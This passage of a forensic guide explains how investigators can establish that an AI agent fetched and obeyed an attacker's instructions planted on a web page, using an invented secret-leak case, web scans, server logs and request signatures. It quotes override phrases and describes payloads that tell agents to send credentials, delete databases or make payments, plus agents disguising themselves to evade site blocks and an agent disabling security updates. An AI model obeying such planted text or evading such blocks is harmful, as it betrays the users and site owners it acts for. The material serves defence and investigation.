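# How to establish that an AI agent fetched and followed an attacker's instructions from the web

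## What the claim says and what has to be shown

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop and connects to tools such as a web browser, a command shell or a payment service. Strangers write much of the text that comes in through those tools, so an attacker can put instructions in a web page, a file or a web service's reply, hoping that someone's agent will read and follow them. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. After an agent has leaked a password or deleted a database, people often blame indirect prompt injection, sometimes correctly. To check, an investigator has to find the hostile text and determine whether it reached the model and whether the model would have behaved differently without it, and no single record covers all of this.

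### How an agent works

The model in an agent takes in text and produces more text. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, does everything else. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness puts together a list of items: standing instructions from the developer (commonly called the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools, some facts about the machine, and the user's request. Whatever the model receives at a given step is its context. The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments, such as the shell tool and a command that prints a file. The model cannot run the command itself, so the harness runs it, appends the output to the list and sends the longer list back to the model. One user request can lead to hundreds of these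 rounds before the model writes its final answer.

Because the list grows, a page that the agent fetched at its third step is normally still in the context at its thirtieth, so a harmful act can come long after the text that prompted it. In a long session, however, a harness may replace the older items with a shorter version, as Codex does. A harmful act can also come from the harness alone, because the harness reads files and starts other programs, sometimes without any model output causing it to.

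### Why fetched text can act as an instruction

A programmer who queries a database can mark which part of the query is a command and which part is data, and the database engine will then never execute the data. Language models have no equivalent. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model only predicts the next token (a fragment of text) from all the text so far. Developers can train a model to give more weight to the user than to a fetched page, or put markers around the page. Both make attacks harder, but in David C's view they impose a distinction that the underlying technology does not make.

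The post's example is a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in the CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The candidate can do this without access to the recruiter's system. Security engineers call this pattern the confused deputy, in which a program with legitimate powers uses them on behalf of someone who lacks them. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a paper that compares agents with operating systems, treats indirect prompt injection as a confused deputy in the original sense.

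*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to describe indirect prompt injection. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing, but this paper pointed out that an attacker could instead place prompts in data that an application was likely to retrieve. It included a condition that is easy to miss: "If retrieved and ingested, these prompts can indirectly control the model". *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) gives a current definition, in which an attacker influences a model by injecting malicious instructions (the payload) into the data or tools that the model uses while it completes the user's query.

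Usage still varies in borderline cases. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) calls injections "implicit" when they arrive through a link preview that a system fetches without anyone asking, and describes ordinary indirect injection as involving content the user explicitly retrieves. That definition of indirect injection is narrower than the 2023 paper's, which already included emails that a spam filter or an assistant processes automatically. The broader definition is more useful to an investigator because some fetches leave no trace in the conversation the user saw.

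### The claim, and an invented case

An endpoint is a web address that programs send requests to. "Rogue endpoint" is an informal label for the claim that such an address served an agent an attacker's instructions and that the agent carried them out.

In an invented case, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a build error in a small web shop's code. The agent runs the build, reads the error message and fetches a documentation page for the library named in the message. It changes one line of a configuration file, runs the build again and reports that it works. The next morning, a colleague reads the log of the company's outbound proxy, the server through which all traffic to the internet passes. The log shows that a few seconds after the fetch, the developer's machine posted the project's secrets, a cloud access key and a payment token, to an address that nobody recognises. The colleague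 opens the documentation page in her browser and finds a paragraph of white text on a white background telling AI assistants to send the secrets file to a "diagnostics" address. She writes in the team's chat that the page hijacked the agent.

She may well be right, but so far she has established only that the page held a payload the next morning and that secrets left the machine. She is guessing that the agent fetched the payload and followed its instructions.

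### The five links

The claim breaks into five statements, and each needs evidence of its own:

- Placement: the attacker's payload was at the address.
- Retrieval: the agent fetched it.
- Ingestion: the payload reached the model.
- Causation: the payload made the model act.
- Effect: the action took place.

Short definitions tend to combine several facts that need separate proof. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines "agent hijacking" in one sentence that starts with an attacker inserting instructions into data and ends with an agent taking harmful actions. That works as a definition, but an investigator who treats it as one fact will tend to prove the easiest part and assume the rest.

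A payload's presence on a web page does not show that an agent retrieved it. Planted payloads exist on the open web, but a page can carry one for months without any agent fetching it. Even an agent that "looked something up" may not have opened the page. For Claude Code, a coding agent, Anthropic's *Tools reference* describes a search tool that returns only titles and addresses, and a separate tool that fetches pages. The fetch tool keeps each response for 15 minutes by default, so the agent may have worked from a copy older than the attacker's edit. It also sends a header that starts with "Claude-User" and asks for a simplified text format in preference to HTML, so a server can recognise the tool and send it a different page from the one a browser gets. The payload the colleague saw in her browser may therefore never have gone to the agent, and a clean page in her browser would not have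 ruled out the site as the source. The page may also hold only part of the payload. Greshake and colleagues described payloads in two stages, where a short first instruction directs the model to fetch a longer one from somewhere else.

Retrieval without ingestion is less obvious and probably more often overlooked. In most cases the main model in Claude Code never sees the page that the fetch tool downloads. A small, fast model reads the page to answer a question ("how do I set the compiler path?"), and the main model receives only the answer. The tool also cuts long pages at a fixed length before the small model reads them. Anthropic keeps fetched pages in a separate context to protect against malicious prompts, according to its security notes for Claude Code. Anthropic also has a fetch service for developers, which according to *Web fetch tool* does not support pages that a browser assembles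 with JavaScript, so the text would lack a payload that appears only after the scripts have run. In the invented case, the small model might have read the white paragraph and passed on one sentence about compiler paths. The payload would then have reached the small model but not the model that issued the tool calls, so any claim of ingestion has to specify which model it means.

A payload can also be in the right model's context without causing the model to follow it. The model may ignore it, or point it out to the user and continue the build. It may also take the requested action for an unrelated reason. This case misleads people because every earlier link holds and the outcome fits. Showing that the payload caused the action requires evidence that the model would not have taken it without the payload, which the order of events cannot provide.

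Last, the model may act on the payload without effect because the harness refuses the tool call, the user declines to approve it, or the network blocks the connection. Anthropic describes this as the purpose of Claude Code's sandbox, which limits the files and addresses a program can reach. Even if an injection succeeds, the keys aren't stolen. Such limits may not cover every tool. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers the shell tool that comes with Codex, but tools from outside servers have to enforce their own rules. An investigator therefore has to check which tool made the call before concluding that a sandbox stopped it. The agent's closing message is not reliable evidence that the attack worked or that it failed. Lan and colleagues' paper focuses on attacks that send data out while the answer on the screen looks harmless, as "the build works" does here.

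### Other explanations for the same event

If the proxy log is correct and the secrets did leave, injection through the documentation page would explain it, but so would several other things, including some everyday faults. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* sorts the risks of agents into misuse by users, misbehaviour by the model and attacks from outside. The last group includes both prompt injection and conventional attacks on the software around the model. A finer division is more useful after an incident, because each explanation below predicts something an investigator can look for.

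**The user or the system prompt asked for it.** The request may look routine, such as setup notes that ask the agent to upload the environment file to a test server. The harder case is a deceived user. Someone emails the developer a prompt that looks helpful, but its ordinary steps include an order to read the credentials and send them out. Anthropic counts this as direct injection because the text arrives through the user. An attacker is responsible, but the attack did not come from the documentation page. An investigator can check the execution trace, the step-by-step record of what the model received, what it produced and which tools ran. If the order to send the file appears there before the fetch, the page is not needed to explain the leak.

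**The model erred, or acted on its own initiative.** The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from four other countries, gives the example of an agent that disables security updates to avoid reboots because its goal is maximum uptime. A coding agent might similarly post a debug log containing secrets to a public text-sharing site to inspect the output there. The destination is the best clue. A model might share a log on its own initiative, but it is very unlikely to pick the exact address in the white paragraph by chance. If the address in the proxy log matches the payload and occurs nowhere else in the context, this explanation is very unlikely. If the address doesn't match, the investigator needs control runs, which repeat the task with the payload removed and everything else unchanged. If the agent leaks just as often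 in those runs, the payload wasn't needed to cause the leak. A related possibility is a backdoor, where an attacker trained the model to misbehave when it meets a certain trigger. NIST's request for information on agent security (2026) lists backdoor attacks separately from hijacking. The trigger could be on the page without containing any instruction.

**The harness ran code that the model never chose to run.** Projects can carry settings files with hooks, which are commands that the harness runs automatically at fixed moments. Anthropic received reports that Claude Code ran such code before the user had agreed to trust the folder, and has since changed the order of those steps. In the invented case, a hook in the shop's repository could have posted the secrets at any time. The build script is a mixed case, because the model asked for the build but not for whatever else the script did. Victim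 telemetry, meaning the records that affected systems make independently of the agent, separates these cases from injection. A process log can show which program opened the connection and which program started that one. If that chain leads back to a hook or the build tool, and the trace contains no tool call for sending the file, the page is less likely to be the cause.

**Other content caused it.** The documentation page is one item in a context that may hold hundreds. Some of these items may come from skills, the instruction files that users install to extend an agent. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) distinguishes an attack in the skill file itself from an attack in text that a harmless skill fetches. *Ring-0 by Default* adds two other possible sources, notes in the agent's long-term memory and the descriptions of its tools. To test whether the page caused the leak, an investigator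 replaces it with a clean copy and leaves everything else unchanged. If the leak persists, another item (or one of the explanations above) is responsible. There are also formal methods for dividing responsibility among the parts of a context.

The claim can be false as worded even when the page is to blame. *SPA* (2026), a paper on defences for agents, points out that an attacker need not write any instruction, because the agent can follow the user's plan faithfully and still use a value that the attacker chose, such as a bank account number. The documentation page might list the attacker's address as the normal setting for "log upload", and the agent might copy it into the configuration. This differs from injection in the wording of the text that reached the model. The difference matters in practice because a filter that looks for commands would find none.

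**A person or ordinary malware did it.** The library that the shop depends on may have contained a program that steals keys, which would have run with or without an agent. Or somebody may have stolen a copy of the agent's credentials. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that actions under a trusted agent's identity produce audit logs that look legitimate, so the agent's name in a log shows little more than whose credentials were used. To check, the investigator compares when and where the request was made with the agent's sessions. If the request came from a machine where no agent session was running, or from a process that the harness did not start, the agent did not make it. If the theft happened through the agent's own tools, the trace should contain the matching call.

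The trace itself may be wrong. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, versions of Claude Code before 2.1.212 could pass an overloaded service's error text to the model as if it were the content of the page. A trace from one of those versions may therefore show text under a page's address that the page never contained. Attackers can also forge information about where text came from. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes forgeries that make an attacker's comment on a code-hosting site look like the maintainer's. The agent's later explanation is even weaker evidence, because it is more model output and not a record of what happened. Comparing independent records can reveal these errors. If the trace contains a fetch at 14:02 but neither the proxy nor the website's server recorded one, the first things to investigate are the trace, the clocks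 and the cache.

These explanations can also combine. A careless system prompt that lets the agent send files anywhere and a payload that supplies an address may both have been necessary, in which case the web page is only part of the explanation.

### Which evidence bears on which link

A web scan collects pages and searches them for payloads. Server logs record who requested a page. Some investigators add a canary, a unique string or address planted so that its later appearance shows who read or used it. In controlled replication, investigators run the same agent on the same task many times, with and without the payload, and compare what it does. In causal attribution, they try to trace the action in a single recorded run back to the part of the context that produced it. An incident report can bear on any link, but it is no more reliable than the records its writer had.

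| Link | What has to be true in the invented case | Evidence that can establish it | Evidence that only points towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placement | The white paragraph was in the page that the server sent to the agent | A stored copy of that response, in the execution trace or at the server | A web scan from another day; the colleague's visit the next morning |
| Retrieval | The agent's fetch tool received that version of the page | The execution trace together with server or proxy logs for the same moment | A server log entry with an agent's name in the header |
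| Ingestion | The paragraph was in the context of the model that issued the tool calls | An execution trace with the full input of that model | A server log of the fetch; a canary from the page that turns up later |
| Causation | Without the paragraph, the model would not have sent the secrets | Controlled replication with control runs; causal attribution on the recorded run | A match between the payload's address and the tool call; the agent's own explanation |
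| Effect | The secrets left the machine and arrived at the unknown address | Victim telemetry: process and network logs, then cloud or payment logs if somebody used the keys | A tool call in the execution trace; the agent's closing message |

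## Scans of the web for planted instructions

Placement is the only link that outsiders can check without access to the agent or its owner's records. In the invented case, a colleague checked it by opening one page. Security companies and academics have searched billions of pages for text that looks like an instruction to an AI system. Four such studies appeared in March and April 2026.

Two of the four studies used Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a snapshot of 2 to 3 billion web pages each month. Google compared snapshots from different months. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). The other two studies came from security companies and used telemetry, the data that a company's own systems collect. *Fooling AI Agents*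 is by Unit 42, a research team at Palo Alto Networks. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* examined ten pages that Forcepoint's systems had flagged.

| Study | Source of the pages | What it counted | Test on a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Monthly Common Crawl snapshots | A relative rise of 32% in the malicious category, November 2025 to February 2026 | None |
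| Khodayari and colleagues | Half of one Common Crawl snapshot, plus two search engines for internet-connected machines | 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages | 5,200 runs of a summarising task |
| Unit 42 | Palo Alto Networks telemetry | 22 techniques, 12 described cases, percentages by intent and method | None |
| Sewani | Forcepoint telemetry, four trigger phrases | Ten payloads | None |

### How a scan works

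A scan starts with a list of phrases, because running a language model over a billion pages would cost too much. Khodayari and colleagues collected known injection phrases from research papers and press reports. They then expanded the list to 3,963 phrases by varying the wording, for example by adding "all" to "ignore previous instructions" or replacing "instructions" with "commands". They used the standard Aho–Corasick algorithm to search for every phrase in a single pass through each document. Their search of Common Crawl returned 27,860 matches.

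Most of those matches were not attacks. Google had the same problem in its early experiments, where most hits came from research papers, teaching material and security articles. Anyone who explains the attack has to quote it, and as Sewani points out, the quoted string looks identical to the real one. The Unit 42 article, for example, reproduces hostile prompts and opens with a notice telling AI agents not to follow them, so a scanner that only matched phrases would probably flag it.

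The next step is to sort the matches by context. Google used its language model, Gemini, to classify the intent of the suspicious text and check whether it fit the surrounding document. People then reviewed the results. Khodayari and colleagues sorted their matches largely by hand. They took 1,000 characters of context around each match, grouped near-identical cases, and opened representative pages in a browser. They counted a match only if the text worked as an instruction to an automated system, rather than describing or quoting one. Of the 27,860 matches, 12,075 met this test, so the raw count was more than twice the true figure.

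As a shortcut, the researchers accepted every match in an HTTP header, the technical information that a server sends before the page. That is reasonable, since people don't write tutorials in headers, but about half of the 15,387 injections were accepted this way.

### How common payloads are, and what they ask for

The confirmed Common Crawl injections were on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Khodayari and colleagues call this "widespread", which may be true in absolute numbers, but an agent that fetched 100 of the scanned pages at random would have less than a one in a thousand chance of fetching one with an injection. The true rate is higher by an unknown amount, because the phrase list misses instructions in other languages, in images or in unfamiliar wording, and Common Crawl leaves out most social media and anything behind a login. Agents also don't fetch pages at random,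 and injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular domains.

The 15,387 injections fall into overlapping categories. The largest group, 8,894, is meant to disrupt whatever system reads the page, mostly by requesting nonsense such as a string of random numbers. There are 4,093 meant to stop AI systems from reusing the content, 3,096 meant to expose bots (for instance, by telling any AI to include a particular word in its reply), and 1,521 that promote a product, a website or a job candidate. Only 13 are meant to extract information. Nine of those request the system prompt, and the other four request secrets, as the white paragraph in the invented case does.

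Google's findings were similar, though it published no counts by type. Its staff found pranks, advice to AI summarisers about what to mention, attempts to get a business recommended, and requests not to crawl the site. One page was designed to lure AI readers to a second page that streams endless text. Staff also found a small number of injections aimed at stealing data and some that would delete a user's files if an agent ran them. They thought most of the injections came from individual site owners experimenting or joking, and they saw few signs of the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025.

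Key-stealing pages are rare in these scans, so the colleague can't argue that her agent must have run into one because agents do so all the time. But that rarity also means it would be a remarkable coincidence if an agent fetched such a page seconds before keys leaked for an unrelated reason. The scans therefore make her suspicion more reasonable, even though they contain no information about her agent.

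The scans also help identify who planted a payload. In Common Crawl, the site's own operator had supplied 80.6% of the injections. Another 17.6% were in material that other people had placed on a platform, such as job postings, and 1.8% were in comments and similar user contributions. So payloads usually come from the site's operator, and often from someone who wants to keep AI systems away. The bot-detecting group includes 598 honeypots, which tell an agent to contact an outside address or do something else that reveals it as a bot. If an agent obeyed one, the proxy log could show a request to an unknown address straight after a page fetch, which would look alarming even though nobody meant to steal anything.

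Page counts are also a poor measure of how many people are planting instructions. Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections into 363 templates, 54 of which cover 95% of all cases. One template, which asks for a story about some topic, appears on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. Another appears on 1,018 hosts, almost exactly the number that send a header named "X-LLM", so a single line of server configuration probably accounts for all of them. Sewani reads shared templates across domains as a sign of "organized tooling", but Khodayari and colleagues, who had far more examples to compare, write that their data does not show coordination. Site owners often copy snippets from one another, so copying seems the likelier explanation for most of the shared templates.

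The 32% rise that Google reported in the malicious category is also hard to interpret, because it is a relative increase and Google did not publish the number of pages it started from. The count could have risen from 25 pages to 33, or from 25,000 to 33,000. The rise is evidence of growing interest, and Google claims no more than that.

### Intent and severity

A scan finds only the text and its surroundings, so any statement about what the author wanted is an interpretation. Unit 42 grades each case as low, medium, high or critical according to what the attacker seems to want, because it has "limited defensive visibility into successful payload engineering techniques", meaning that it seldom sees which payloads work. It gives a low grade to an instruction to print the word "cabbage" five million times and a critical grade to a hidden line telling an AI to delete its database, though a critical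 payload may never have reached an agent that had a database to delete.

Unit 42's percentages also describe only the content of the planted texts. Data destruction is the apparent aim in 14.2% of its detections. The share differs between samples, and the nearest category in the academic study, injections containing destructive commands, makes up about 1%. Neither sample represents what agents encounter in practice.

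Some planted instructions are so elaborate that they are hard to dismiss as jokes. Unit 42's main case is a scam advertisement for "military glasses", with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contains 24 injection attempts telling AI systems that review advertisements to approve it. Some are in text of zero size or positioned off the screen, some are encoded, and some repeat the instruction in several languages. However, Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack succeeded against an ad-checking system in actual use.

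Other cases are much less clear, and Sewani tends to choose the most malicious interpretation. He classes one of his ten payloads as credential theft because it asks for an API key. But the same text tells the AI not to "spit out the flag", and in hacking contests the flag is the secret string players have to find, so the page may well be a puzzle. Another payload tells the AI to refuse to discuss the page on copyright grounds and to write a poem about corn instead. Sewani calls this a sophisticated denial-of-service attack, though it could as easily be the work of a blogger who dislikes scrapers. A third, which tells an agent to send $5,000 through PayPal, comes from a site that is also on Unit 42's list, so an investigator shouldn't add the two companies' collections together as if they were independent.

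### What a scan can miss

Every scan records a page as it was when someone copied it. An investigator needs to know what the server sent when the agent requested the page, which may have been months before or after the scan.

Khodayari and colleagues measured how long payloads last by checking older copies of their pages in the Internet Archive. Where an older copy existed, 93% of pages already had an injection three months before the crawl, and 66% had one a year before. These figures can make payloads look more durable than they are, because the method starts from pages that had a payload in October 2025 and misses any payloads that had appeared and disappeared before then. In January 2026, the researchers rechecked the injections that had been in ordinary page elements and found that about a third had disappeared, some because a job listing had closed or a form had changed.

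For the documentation page, the useful stored copies are therefore the last one before the fetch and the first one after it. A copy from the same season isn't enough. If both copies contain the white paragraph, it was very probably there when the agent fetched the page. If only the later copy has it, someone may have added it after the leak.

A scan that finds no planted instructions proves even less, because it can miss them. The ad-review page decodes some of its instructions with a script that runs after a delay, so a scanner that reads only the source code will not find those in readable form. A site can also send the instructions only to AI agents and give crawlers a harmless page, which Khodayari and colleagues list among the limits of their study.

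Scans can also find payloads that pose no danger to a particular agent. Many agents' fetch tools pass a page's text to the model but drop the headers, so the model would never receive the half of the academic collection's payloads that are in headers.

### Testing whether the payloads work

Of the four studies, only the academic one checked whether any model follows the planted instructions it found. Khodayari and colleagues picked 100 distinct prompts from their collection and asked 13 models to summarise the pages they came from. Each model received every page in four forms: plain text, HTML, the raw server response with its headers, and a structured outline of the page as a browser displays it. The researchers read the outputs of all 5,200 runs to see whether the model had followed the planted instruction instead of summarising.

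It had done so in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The form of the page made a large difference:

| Form of the page | Runs in which the model followed the payload | Runs that ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Outline of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The researchers argue that models followed more payloads in plain text because it removes the signs that an instruction was hidden. HTML can show that a paragraph has a font size of zero, for example, but in plain text that paragraph looks like any other. Small models did worst, following 8% of the payloads in plain text. The low figures for HTML and raw responses are partly misleading, because many of those pages were too long for the model's context and the run failed before the model could follow or refuse the instruction.

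In six runs the model pointed out the injection and complied anyway, for example by switching to German as instructed. A warning about a suspicious page in an agent's output therefore does not prove that the agent ignored the page's instructions.

These percentages don't measure the chance that an agent will be hijacked, because the models had no tools and one simple task, and most payloads asked for odd text rather than an action. The paper says that full agents could be more or less susceptible, and that it did not measure whether an injected instruction carries over into later tool calls. The test does show that some of these payloads can influence a model once they reach it, so not all of them are harmless.

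Evidence of victims is even scarcer. The security company Zscaler ran its own agent against two malicious sites it had found. The wallet behind one of them had received some payments, but according to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, they did not match the amount the site asked for.

### From "payload found" to "agents hijacked"

Several reports about these scans claim much more than the scans support. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) covers them accurately. It describes the Google and Forcepoint payloads as traps waiting for an agent, and notes that neither team found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

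Google and Forcepoint reported finding planted text on web pages, but two articles presented these findings as attacks on agents in use. AI News (2026), covering the same Google study, wrote that public web pages are "actively hijacking enterprise AI agents" and attributed the warning to Google's researchers. Google's text does not describe a single hijacked agent, and the article's main example, a recruiting agent that emails out the staff directory, is a hypothetical introduced with the word "Picture". Freestone (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat*, wrote that Google and Forcepoint had reported the attack as "now being executed against production AI systems".

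The original reports are partly to blame. Unit 42's summary says that indirect prompt injection is "being actively weaponized", which is fair if it means that people with hostile aims are publishing payloads. Many readers will take it to mean that the payloads are working, and the careful wording about ad-checking systems comes much further down. Sewani's conclusion goes further, saying that in every case an agent takes in the page and "a real-world action executes". His ten entries describe where each payload was and how it was hidden, but none describes an agent that read it. A later explainer from Forcepoint calls the same ten payloads "working attacks", although Sewani reports no test of whether they work.

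The most serious example is a security advisory, because defenders treat advisories as records of fact. AgentGuard's *Web-based indirect prompt injection in agent browsing*, which credits Unit 42, reports under "Observed outcomes" that agents asked to summarise an article instead sent the user's environment to an attacker's address. Unit 42's article contains no such observation. It lists sensitive data leaks among attackers' aims, and the advisory presents that aim as something that happened.

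Agents may well have obeyed some of these pages, but a scan could not detect this because the crawler collects only the pages. A reader can test any claim of live exploitation by looking for a particular agent, the time it fetched the page and the action it then took. If the colleague cited the AgentGuard advisory as a precedent for what happened to the web shop's keys, she would be relying on a case that lacks all three.

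## Server logs and honeypots

The server that holds a page may keep a list of visitors, which a crawler's copy of the page doesn't include. Most web servers write one line to an access log for every request. The line normally has the time, the visitor's network address, the path of the requested file, a status code, the number of bytes sent, and the user-agent string, a short text that names the visiting program. For the documentation page in the invented case, a line from the right second with the web shop's network address would be good evidence of retrieval.

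The byte count can also help with placement. If the page is 18,200 bytes long without the white paragraph and 18,750 with it, a log line showing 18,750 suggests that the visitor got the payload, provided that nothing else on the page had changed and the server compressed both versions the same way. A status code of 200 means that the server sent the page, while 304 means that it sent no page because the visitor's stored copy was still current.

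An access log normally doesn't include a copy of what the server sent or show what the visitor did with the page afterwards, though the agent's own record of the fetch may cover that. The site's operator, who often planted the payload, owns the log and can delete or invent entries. Many sites use a content delivery network, a company that stores copies of their pages and answers requests for them. The network controls its own log, so an investigator should ask for that as well.

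### Identifying the visitor

A user-agent string is easy to fake, because a program can send any text. A real agent's string may also look like an ordinary browser's. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a draft standard by engineers at Cloudflare and Google, point out that an agent working through the Chromium browser may have reason to present itself as Chromium so that pages display properly. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report on detecting AI agents that carry out cyberattacks, cite a survey of 30 agents in which six posed as human visitors, using Chrome-like strings and what looked like home internet connections.

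Network addresses are harder to fake, because the server sends the page to the address that made the request, and a visitor who gave a false one would never receive it. Some AI companies publish the ranges their agents use, but it can still be hard to tell which program used an address. Meunier and Major describe how a cloud company publishes a range as its own and an agent company that rents machines there publishes it too, which leaves little to show who is using it. A coding agent that runs on a developer's laptop won't have an address in any vendor's range. In the invented case, the site's log would show the address of the web shop's outbound proxy, and it would show the same address if the developer had opened the page in a browser. The colleague can still look for a line in the site's log that matches her proxy log to the second.

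Cryptographic signatures are the hardest to fake. The agent's operator creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it publishes at a web address. For each request, the agent's software signs certain parts of the request with the private key and sends the signature along with the public key's address, a creation time and an expiry time. The server fetches the public key and uses it to verify the signature. The general method is called HTTP Message Signatures, and Web Bot Auth sets the rules for using it with bots and agents.

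A valid signature proves that someone holding a key from that address signed those parts of the request. Meunier and Major make clear that it does not prove who operates the agent or whether the agent is harmless. The signature covers only the request, so it also cannot show which version of a page the server sent back.

An agent can comply with the draft by signing little more than the name of the site. That signature is valid for any page on the site until it expires, and the draft recommends that it expire within 24 hours. Anyone who sees the request can reuse the signature, including the site's operator. A dishonest operator could therefore take the signature from an agent's visit to the home page and attach it to an invented visit to the page with the payload. Signing the path as well prevents the operator from reusing the signature for a different page.

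Ordinary access logs leave out the signature headers, the values they cover and a copy of the public key, all of which an investigator needs to check a signature months later. Under the draft, operators should remove old keys from the published list, so the key may no longer be there by then.

| Evidence of identity | What a forger needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| User-agent string | A line of text | Whether the named agent was involved at all |
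| Address in a published range | A machine in that range | Which customer or program used the machine |
| Signature over the site's name | A copy of a recent signed request to that site | Which page the agent asked for |
| Signature over the full address | The private key, or a copy of the same request before it expires | What the server sent, and for whom the agent was working |

Web Bot Auth is still a draft. The September 2026 version comes from a working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, and it expires in March 2027 unless a new version replaces it. Few agents are known to sign their requests. Elimelech, in *web-bot-auth*, names OpenAI's Operator and says that Google is experimenting with signatures for its own agent. Raman, in *AWS Just Backed Signed Bot Traffic. Here's How HTTP Message Signatures Work*, reports that signing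 is available in preview in Amazon's browser service for agents. Both are secondary sources, and Raman's is a vendor's blog. Most requests carry no signature, so a missing one is not evidence that the visitor was a person or that an agent was hiding.

### Hits that mislead

If the documentation site's operator is honest and sends the colleague the log, she may find several visits to the page around the time of the leak, including some unrelated to her agent.

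She may have caused one of the visits herself. If she pasted the page's address into the team's chat, the chat service probably fetched the page to build a link preview. Mail filters and other security scanners also open links, often under the name of an ordinary browser so that a hostile site won't recognise them. These visits happen after someone shares the link, so she can rule out any that came after the leak. A preview fetched before the leak is harder to rule out, because Lan and colleagues showed that preview text can carry an injection to a model.

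Search crawlers can also be mistaken for agents, because one company may run several programs with similar names. Perplexity, an AI search company, uses PerplexityBot to build a search index and Perplexity-User to fetch pages when a user asks a question. A visit from an indexing crawler does not show that any agent was working on a task, but the indexed text may reach an agent weeks later through search results without adding a line to the server's log.

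Caches also keep some reads out of the server log. Claude Code's fetch tool caches pages for 15 minutes, so an agent can use a page twice in that time and leave only one log entry. A content delivery network can serve its own copy of a page, leaving no entry on the site's server. A missing entry is therefore weak evidence that the agent never read the page, unless the investigator has checked every cache between the agent and the server.

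The requested path can show that a real agent visited the site without reading the page. Many well-behaved agents first request robots.txt, the file in which a site states where bots may go, and some go no further. The requests around a hit can also help distinguish a browser from a simple fetch tool. A browser normally loads a page's images, styles and scripts within a second or two, while a simple fetch tool requests only the page.

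### Cloudflare and Perplexity

Attribution can be hard even for a company that sees an enormous amount of traffic, as a public dispute in August 2025 showed. Cloudflare, which runs a content delivery network and sells protection against bots, had received complaints that Perplexity could still describe pages whose owners had blocked its crawlers. *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025) describes how Cloudflare then tested this. Its engineers bought new domains that no search engine had indexed, used robots.txt to forbid all bots, and blocked both of Perplexity's declared crawlers. When they asked Perplexity about the domains, it still described their content in detail.

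Cloudflare reported that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, requests came with the user-agent string of Chrome on a Mac, from addresses outside Perplexity's published range. It said it had recognised these requests by "a combination of machine learning and network signals". It put the disguised traffic at 3 to 6 million requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million under the declared name. Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT, which read robots.txt and stopped. Cloudflare then removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

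Perplexity's spokesperson called the post a sales pitch and said that the screenshots showed "no content was accessed" and that the bot "isn't even ours", according to CyberScoop's *AI company Perplexity is sneaking to get around blocks on crawlers*. In a later, fuller reply, quoted in TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools*, Perplexity said that the 3 to 6 million requests were unrelated traffic from BrowserBase, a company that rents out browsers in the cloud, and that it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through BrowserBase itself. iTnews' *Cloudflare and Perplexity slug it out over alleged AI bot block evasion* reported that Perplexity also argued that an assistant fetching a page for a user is not a crawler, and that Cloudflare's systems could not tell the two apart.

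Cloudflare had made two claims, which can be judged separately. The claim about the test domains is fairly strong. If an answer contains text that existed only on a new, unindexed page, Perplexity's system got that text from somewhere, even if the user-agent string was false. The BrowserBase explanation does little to weaken this claim, because a page that BrowserBase fetches on Perplexity's instructions is still a page that Perplexity retrieved, and 45,000 requests a day could easily include a few test sites.

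The claim about millions of requests is weaker. It depends on a fingerprint that Cloudflare did not publish, so outsiders can't check whether it matches only Perplexity's traffic or that of every BrowserBase customer. By Perplexity's figures, the company accounted for at most 1.5% of the disguised traffic.

Canaries could have settled the first claim. A server can put a different random word in every response and record which visitor got which word. If the disguised visitor received "heron-4417" at 10:03 and Perplexity's answer a few seconds later contained "heron-4417", that request supplied the answer. Cloudflare's post doesn't mention doing this. Checking the traffic figure would have required BrowserBase's records of which customer ordered each request, or Perplexity's own records of its fetches. Signatures would also help in similar cases in the future. Meunier and Major give an example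 in which an agent and a rented browser both sign the same request, so the log shows that the browser forwarded a request the agent had signed.

### Pages that only agents receive

Someone who visits the page later may not see what the agent received, because pages change and some servers send agents a different version. In July 2026 the researcher Ayush Paul used a fake coffee-shop website to demonstrate an attack on Claude. The site sent its hostile text only to visitors with "Claude-User" in the user-agent string, which made the attack harder to spot, according to the programmer and blogger Willison (2026).

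She can repeat the request with the agent's user-agent string. If the white paragraph appears only then, someone set up the server to aim the text at agents, which a normal scan could not have shown. A clean page proves much less, because the server may select its targets by network address, by the format they request, or by whether they have visited before. Signed requests would make this sorting more reliable, and Meunier and Major list serving different content to bots among the legitimate uses of their protocol. Her test will also leave a line in the site's log that looks like a visit from an agent, so she should record the time of the test and the address she used.

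Whoever has access to the server should save what it sends before anyone repairs it. A screenshot is no use, since white text on a white background doesn't show up in one. The useful material is:

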